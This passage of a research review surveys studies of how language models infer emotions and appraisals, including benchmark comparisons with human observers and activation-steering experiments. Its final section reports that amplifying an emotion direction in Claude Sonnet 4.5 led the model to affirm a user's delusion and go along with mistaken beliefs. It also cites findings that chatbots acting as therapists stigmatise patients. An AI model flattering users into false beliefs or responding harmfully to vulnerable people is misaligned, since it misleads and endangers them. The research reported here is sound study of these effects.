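In the 2024 abstract, the authors wrote that their results suggest the models "have acquired a human-like understanding of emotions". In the revised abstract, they wrote that the models "seem to have acquired a conceptual understanding". The new sentence is more cautious because of "seem", and it no longer compares the models with people. But "conceptual" is not clearly a weaker claim, because it concerns how a model organises its idea of an emotion such as frustration, and a model could give the answers people usually give while having quite different concepts. The revised discussion section is also less guarded than the abstract.

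Gandhi and colleagues left open how a network's weights and activations represent this kind of reasoning and what training data it requires. They also didn't settle how much of it comes from pretraining on large amounts of text and how much from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Other groups have since worked on parts of these questions. The later studies discussed here all use different test items from the original 1,280, so they test the paper's conclusion rather than its original scores.

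### When a real person holds the answer

Amy is invented, so nobody can ask her how she felt. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,000 people's accounts of a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally. A chatbot helped the participants put together their accounts, which were about 95 words each. The participants then explained how they had interpreted the event, rated it on 22 appraisal questions and chose all the positive and negative emotions that applied. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the text and answered the same questions about the writer. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same.

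The writer's own report was the answer key. A reader could therefore give a perfectly typical answer and be wrong.

| What the observer or model had to judge | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal ratings (error, lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Negative emotions, scored per account | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotions, scored per account | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
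| Positive emotions, all labels pooled | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |

The emotion scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are highest when an observer names all the emotions the writer chose and no others. Both models beat the average human observer on appraisals and negative emotions. On positive emotions, the models did clearly worse than people when the researchers scored each account separately and averaged the results (example-F1), but about as well when the researchers pooled all the labels. The models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration.

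This is better evidence for the first premise than the original study could give. The models are judging real events and, at least for negative emotions, the best of them come closer to what the writer reported than most readers would.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether good answers came from good reasoning. They chose cases where the writer and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale, such as when the writer felt in control and the observer thought otherwise. They gave each model the account with the writer's explanation, and then with the observer's. If a model relies on appraisals, its answers should shift in the same direction as the human ratings. The answers from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 mostly did. Llama 3.1 and PsyLLM, a model fine-tuned on counselling dialogues, responded more weakly. Both had still scored higher than the human observers on negative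 emotions, so a model can evidently score well on emotions without relying much on appraisals.

In another test, each model wrote its own explanation of how the writer had appraised the event, then answered with that explanation added to the account. Most models got worse at predicting appraisals and the intensity of emotions. GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions fell by about 0.10, which put it below the human observers. When the researchers added the writer's explanation instead, every model predicted the appraisals better, so the models could use a correct explanation even though they often could not produce one.

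The two tasks require different reasoning, so this result need not conflict with the gain from chain-of-thought prompting that Gandhi and colleagues found. The model only has to combine stated facts to follow Amy's story, but with a real account it often has to guess what the writer wanted or believed. A wrong guess then becomes part of the evidence for the next step. Sun and colleagues also noticed that the models' explanations tended towards exaggerated emotional language, which harms a rating of intensity more than a choice between two colleges.

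The answer keys also differ. Reasoning about what people usually feel in a situation may make a model agree more with most readers but less with the person who was actually in it.

Sun and colleagues also tested the spread of answers by sampling each model repeatedly and comparing its ratings with those of the five observers. The variation in a model's ratings was a poor guide to which appraisals the observers disagreed about. For the best model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.20, where zero would mean no relationship. It rose only to 0.28 when the researchers supplied the observers' personal profiles and explanations. But they ran this test on just four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so we can't infer from it how GPT-5.2 or Claude would do. With only five observers per account, the measure of human disagreement is also rough.

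### Neater emotions than people have

The same emotion also varies from one situation to the next. Guilt about a forgotten birthday may involve different appraisals from guilt about a lie. A group at Pennsylvania State University studied this variety in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) and revised the paper in 2026 with newer models.

The researchers wrote 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. For each one, participants imagined having been in the situation and felt a named emotion, then rated the situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it required. The researchers recruited 72 people and kept the ratings of the 41 who passed the attention checks and completed enough of the task. They put the same questions to eight models, then trained a simple classifier to identify each scenario's emotion from the 17 ratings.

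The classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the 15 emotions) of between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings, but only 0.26 with people's. Guessing would give about 0.07. These scores measure how closely each emotion is tied to one pattern of appraisals, not how well people recognise emotions, since the scenario had already named the emotion. The tie is close in the models' ratings, while emotions overlap much more in people's. For example, the classifier labelled 47% of people's shame scenarios as guilt, against 23% for the models.

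Some of this gap could be noise. Each human profile averages the ratings of only a few people (3.7 on average), so different raters might have produced a different profile. The researchers estimated this sampling error for each average as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of raters. They then added random noise of the same size to the models' ratings and ran the classifier again. The models' scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, still at least twice the human score.

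The correction may be incomplete because it adds noise to each rating independently. A real person's quirks affect many ratings at once, and the researchers found these quirks were fairly stable. Still, noise would have to explain far more than they estimated for the difference to disappear.

The researchers averaged the human ratings for each scenario, so their results do not show whether models capture disagreement between people. They also asked people only about themselves, while affective cognition concerns others. But when they asked the models about someone else's situation, the models' emotions separated even more sharply.

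The researchers also asked people and models which appraisals best distinguish two emotions, such as pride and happiness. The models' answers matched the pattern in their own ratings moderately well, with correlations of up to 0.55. For people the correlation was 0.06, no better than chance, so the models followed the theory of emotion attributed to people more consistently than people did.

A model whose concepts of emotion are as tidy as the table behind Gandhi and colleagues' labels may do well on the stories in their original test. It may also be good at giving the majority's answer, because individual differences largely cancel out in a majority. So it could agree with people on many items and still have concepts of emotion unlike theirs.

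*Too Categorical to be Human* also has evidence on where the neatness comes from. It compares versions of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at different stages of training. The model's ratings for a single emotion were more uniform than people's from the start. The sharp boundaries between emotions appeared in a middle stage that used a lot of reasoning-heavy text, and the later training that shapes the model into an assistant changed little. This is one family of small models, but the results suggest that the last stage may not be the cause of the neatness.

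### Who was responsible

None of the stories about Amy or Sarah varies who caused the outcome, though in ordinary life this often distinguishes one emotion from another. Someone cheated by a business partner may be angry at the partner or regret trusting them.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested whether models take this into account. They wrote 432 stories about a game show, a business deal or a relationship, all based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. The researchers varied the two decisions, whether the main character thought the result was fair, and whom the character held accountable. The outcome and its perceived fairness affected the models' ratings of emotions, but accountability made hardly any difference. In a second task, the models had to infer what had happened from the character's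 emotion. They tended to link anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character cooperated and the other person did not.

The models also had to choose the character's main emotion from six options, and were right 52% to 58% of the time. That figure is harder to interpret because Yeo and Jaidka took the right answers from appraisal theory and did not collect human answers to the same stories. A model that departs from the theory may be answering as people would, and the same is true of a model that departs from Gandhi and colleagues' own labels.

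The finding about accountability doesn't depend on those labels, but it comes from three small open models and OpenAI's o3-mini, all now old. Newer models seem to have a milder form of the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that their six models had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, and did relatively well at judging whether an event mattered to the person. The trouble with control and accountability looks rather human, because children also learn to reason about them relatively late, as Sun and colleagues point out.

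### Changing the model instead of the story

In a behavioural test, researchers change the story and see whether the answer changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's internal state while keeping the story the same.

They used short descriptions of events from people's lives, which the writers had labelled with an emotion and rated on a set of appraisals. One of these was other-agency, or how far somebody else had caused the event. As a model reads a description, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fitted a linear formula that estimates the other-agency rating from these numbers, which gave them a direction in the space of activations along which the appraisal increases. They removed the parts of this direction that overlapped with other appraisals,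 then added the remainder to the activations partway through the network:

x ← x + β × z / ‖z‖

Here x is the model's activations, z is the direction for other-agency, ‖z‖ is its length, and β sets the size and sign of the change. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, a positive β shifted the inferred emotions towards anger and a negative β shifted them towards guilt. Appraisal theory predicts this, since people tend to be angry about what others have done and guilty about what they have done themselves.

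The model's answers depend on something inside it that tracks an appraisal, and changing it shifts the answers in the expected direction. A questionnaire score could not show this. The effect also depended on the layer the researchers changed. Changes in early layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and changes in late layers had no effect.

This still does not prove that the model reasons from appraisals to emotions. Tak and colleagues caution that the two may only be correlated inside the model, or that emotion may influence appraisal instead. The direction for other-agency might partly represent anger. The researchers also analyzed only descriptions for which the model had given the same emotion as the writer. A model may also contain such a direction but make little use of it when it processes an ordinary story, which would fit the small role of accountability in Yeo and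 Jaidka's results.

### Inferring feelings and treating people well

Gandhi and colleagues hope that models' grasp of emotion could help develop new kinds of mental health support. They also warn that people could misuse such models to manipulate or deceive. Both possibilities depend on what a model does once it has worked out how someone feels, which the test items don't cover. For example, a model gets full credit for saying that Amy is disappointed, without having to show what it would say to her.

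Ong has since co-written a study of chatbots as therapists with Jared Moore and others, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). The title states the study's conclusion, and both faults it names are in how the chatbots behave. A therapist or chatbot can correctly recognize that a patient is ashamed and still respond in a way that makes the shame worse.

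Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have shown that a model's behavior is easy to change. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words such as "loving" and "calm". They do not claim that the model feels anything. In one test, a user says that their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. The unaltered model politely disagrees, explains that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggests sealing a dated painting in front of a witness, and says that the fear is worth talking to someone about.

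The researchers then strengthened the "loving" direction and asked again. The model encouraged the user to paint sunrises and healing "instead of fearing your gift". The model recognises the user's fear in both replies, so a test of emotion inference would not distinguish them, but the second also confirms a delusion. Weakening the same direction made the model reject the belief more bluntly than usual. Across the full set of conversations, strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and weakening them made it harsher.
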